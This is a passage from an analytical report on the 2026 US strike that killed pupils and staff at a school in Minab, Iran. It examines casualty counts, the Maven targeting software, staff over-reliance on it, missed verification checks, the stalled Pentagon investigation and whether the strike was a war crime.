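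The counts that separate children from adults nearly agree on the number of children and differ mainly on the number of adults. The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two US strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, so the mission seems to have adopted the prosecutor's figure. The breakdown Shalev gives for that figure (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) adds up to 155.

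In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that only sources within the Iranian regime had confirmed any number. The independent count of 157 partly addresses her objection.

### What the Maven Smart System did

Maven combines several kinds of software and is not a purely rule-based aid. Staff entered the Minab site into it with other potential targets, under the old IRGC category. The Los Angeles Times reported that the site "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets".

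That wording leaves open whether the software ranked the site, staff ranked it with the software's help, or both. No published evidence shows that software chose the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) writes that Maven can suggest possible targets. But he also writes that the compound had probably been on a list the US built up over decades, in which case nobody needed software to find it. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Hegseth in March whether Maven had helped identify the site as a target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly during its investigation.

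The better-documented failure is that a stored category was treated as fact as it passed from one stage to the next. The false category could have given the school a high priority whether written rules, a learned model or an officer with a printed list ranked the targets. Just Security suggests that software could make such an error worse by giving an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". That is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence of what users saw on their screens.

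### Two accounts of who was at fault

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

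The officials and Palantir could both be right, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users rely on it for something else. If Maven had no function for finding stale records, the absence of a warning was no evidence that a record was current. Suppose that 6.8% of seven-year-old records are wrong, as in the earlier example of ageing data. If a checker caught four-fifths of them and raised no false alarms, the chance that an unflagged record was wrong would fall to about 1.4%. An officer who wrongly believed the software had such a checker would think the risk was about a fifth of its true size.

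This would be over-reliance even if every calculation in Maven was correct, and the result would be close to an error of omission. How much blame the software's design deserves depends partly on whether Maven showed when anyone had last observed the building. If it did, users overlooked a visible warning. If it did not, an old category would have looked the same as one assigned the day before.

In an account published in March, Albergotti attributed the strike to human error. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had failed to recognise small changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

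He goes further, writing that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in more information than people can. Whether it would avoid the error depends on what information it receives. Software might well have found the new walls by comparing old and new images, but it would have repeated the entry if it had used only the target database.

In both accounts, people made the original mistake by leaving a false category in place. The accounts differ on whether trust in the software later removed a chance to catch it. The officials in the Bloomberg investigation are the better source on this question, because they had direct access to the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke six months after Albergotti's article. They may still have reasons to favour one explanation, and Palantir has a commercial reason to deny that trust in the software played a part. The full report could show how many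 staff held the mistaken expectation and whether any skipped a check because of it.

### Which checks could have caught the error

| Check | Did it exist? | Did staff use it? | Could it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the intelligence | Yes | Unclear how thoroughly | Yes, if somebody looked beyond the database entry |
| Legal review | Yes | Details not public | Unlikely, if the lawyer saw only the old category |
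| Human review in the last 24 to 48 hours | Yes, as usual practice | Details not public | Only by comparing old and new images |
| Image comparison by software | Yes, on request | Unknown | Probably, because the walls and entrances were new |
| The analyst's remarks of 2019 | Yes, in an unconnected system | Apparently not | Yes, as a reason to look again |
| A public search | Yes | No sign that anyone acted on one | Yes |
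| Review by civilian-harm staff | Yes, but not compulsory | No | Possibly |
| A warning from Maven about stale data | Apparently not before the strike | Some staff expected it | Depends on the data it could read |

Just Security points out that US doctrine requires targeting officers to use current data and consult all kinds of intelligence, so the rules did not allow them to accept an inherited label without checking it. A military lawyer also takes part at each level. But a lawyer who received a file describing an IRGC naval building would have seen a lawful target, because the mistake was factual rather than legal.

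Albergotti's description of normal practice suggests a weakness in how the image checks were arranged. Human reviewers look over the targets in the last day or two before a strike, and they ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel only if they notice an anomaly. If a school looked like an ordinary building to a reviewer with an old file, the reviewer would not ask for the comparison.

The comparison could be made first instead. If all 1,000 first-day targets had been fixed sites and each had needed ten minutes, checking them would have taken 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. That is a modest effort for a headquarters about to start a war. The ten minutes is an assumption, and doubtful results would need more time, but there would probably have been time for a first check even on a shortened schedule.

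A public search would have been quicker still. The school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. But the search would have had to start from the building's location, because the school was on the same block as the IRGC compound, and a search for the compound's name might have found only more evidence of a base.

The civilian-harm staff were supposed to examine such surroundings. The Biden administration built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that several teams had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

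Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the group in planning. Its reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person 62 working days and ten people a little over six. Restoring the posts would therefore not have been enough if the team had joined the planning only in the last few days. The team would have had to choose which sites to examine, and might have left out a building that appeared to be military. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

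Vetting, legal review and Maven could all repeat the false entry, no matter how many people took part. New images, the 2019 remarks and a public search came from sources other than that entry.

### The investigations

Early in March, a preliminary military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and that the cause was a targeting error based on old data. Just Security reports that investigators were considering human error, AI-assisted software or both, although officials thought AI was unlikely to have played a role.

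President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the full investigation, begun in March, had been almost complete for several months. The Pentagon says it is still going on. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers called for the release of the findings in July. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm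 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the elections, there was still no official explanation of the causes, according to the Russian news report *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026).

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts set up by the Human Rights Council, published its own findings in September. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times without receiving a reply. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the statements quoted by the Associated Press, they attack the Human Rights Council but do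 not dispute any particular fact about the school.

### Whether it was a war crime

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the US had failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the building's military status. Anzalone summarises this as a finding that the US "intentionally targeted" the school building. The mission found that US forces aimed at the building, but it did not find that they knew children were inside. It relied on recklessness to establish the state of mind required for the crime, and it treated outdated intelligence as the likely explanation.

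Just Security's analysis, written when only the preliminary findings were known, also concludes that the strike broke the law but doubts that it was a war crime. It says that hitting a civilian building was one breach and that failing to take all reasonable steps to verify the target would be a separate one.

In the US view, a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful is a defence to the first, so a planner might argue that the database justified such a belief. According to Just Security, relying on data that were years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the target was a fixed building, US intelligence could observe the area, and commercial satellite images showed the change of use.

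Just Security assesses criminal responsibility under the stricter standard of the International Criminal Court's statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge. If nobody in the targeting chain knew that the building was a school, the strike falls well short of that standard. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst or contractor could not be charged with it.

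The two assessments differ largely because they use different standards. It is also hard to decide whose state of mind counts. The analyst of 2019 knew that the site had changed but could not have known about a strike seven years later, while the planners knew about the strike but, as far as the public evidence shows, not about the remarks. The government collectively had enough information to doubt the target, but a criminal court would need to find one person who was aware of the risk and went ahead. The mission's finding concerns the United States as a whole, uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, and is not binding. Evidence that someone received a warning, or knowingly skipped a compulsory check, would make a case against an individual much stronger.

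In November Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said that Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited Press TV. Some of the lawsuits had not yet been registered. The 1992 dismissal of the Flight 655 case suggests that the American suits will face serious obstacles. Iran was also considering going to the International Criminal Court, but it would first have to accept the court's jurisdiction.

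### What has changed since

Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target, and for inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

That shows the functions can find something, but not how much they miss. A test with planted errors could measure this if some of the errors were outdated database entries for buildings whose use had changed, as in Minab. The new functions could have found the analyst's remarks only if they could read the system that held them, and it is not publicly known whether they can read such systems now.

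The additions also make it more important to tell users exactly what Maven checks, because before the strike some staff apparently trusted it to do something it could not do. Many users will be new, now that every Marine Corps command has access.

Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, with technical experts and some foreign allies. Cooper had told Congress earlier in the year that the command was working to improve in this area. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft would also require the report's release. Negotiators were still working on a final text in mid-October. Under the House version, the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon described the investigation as unfinished.
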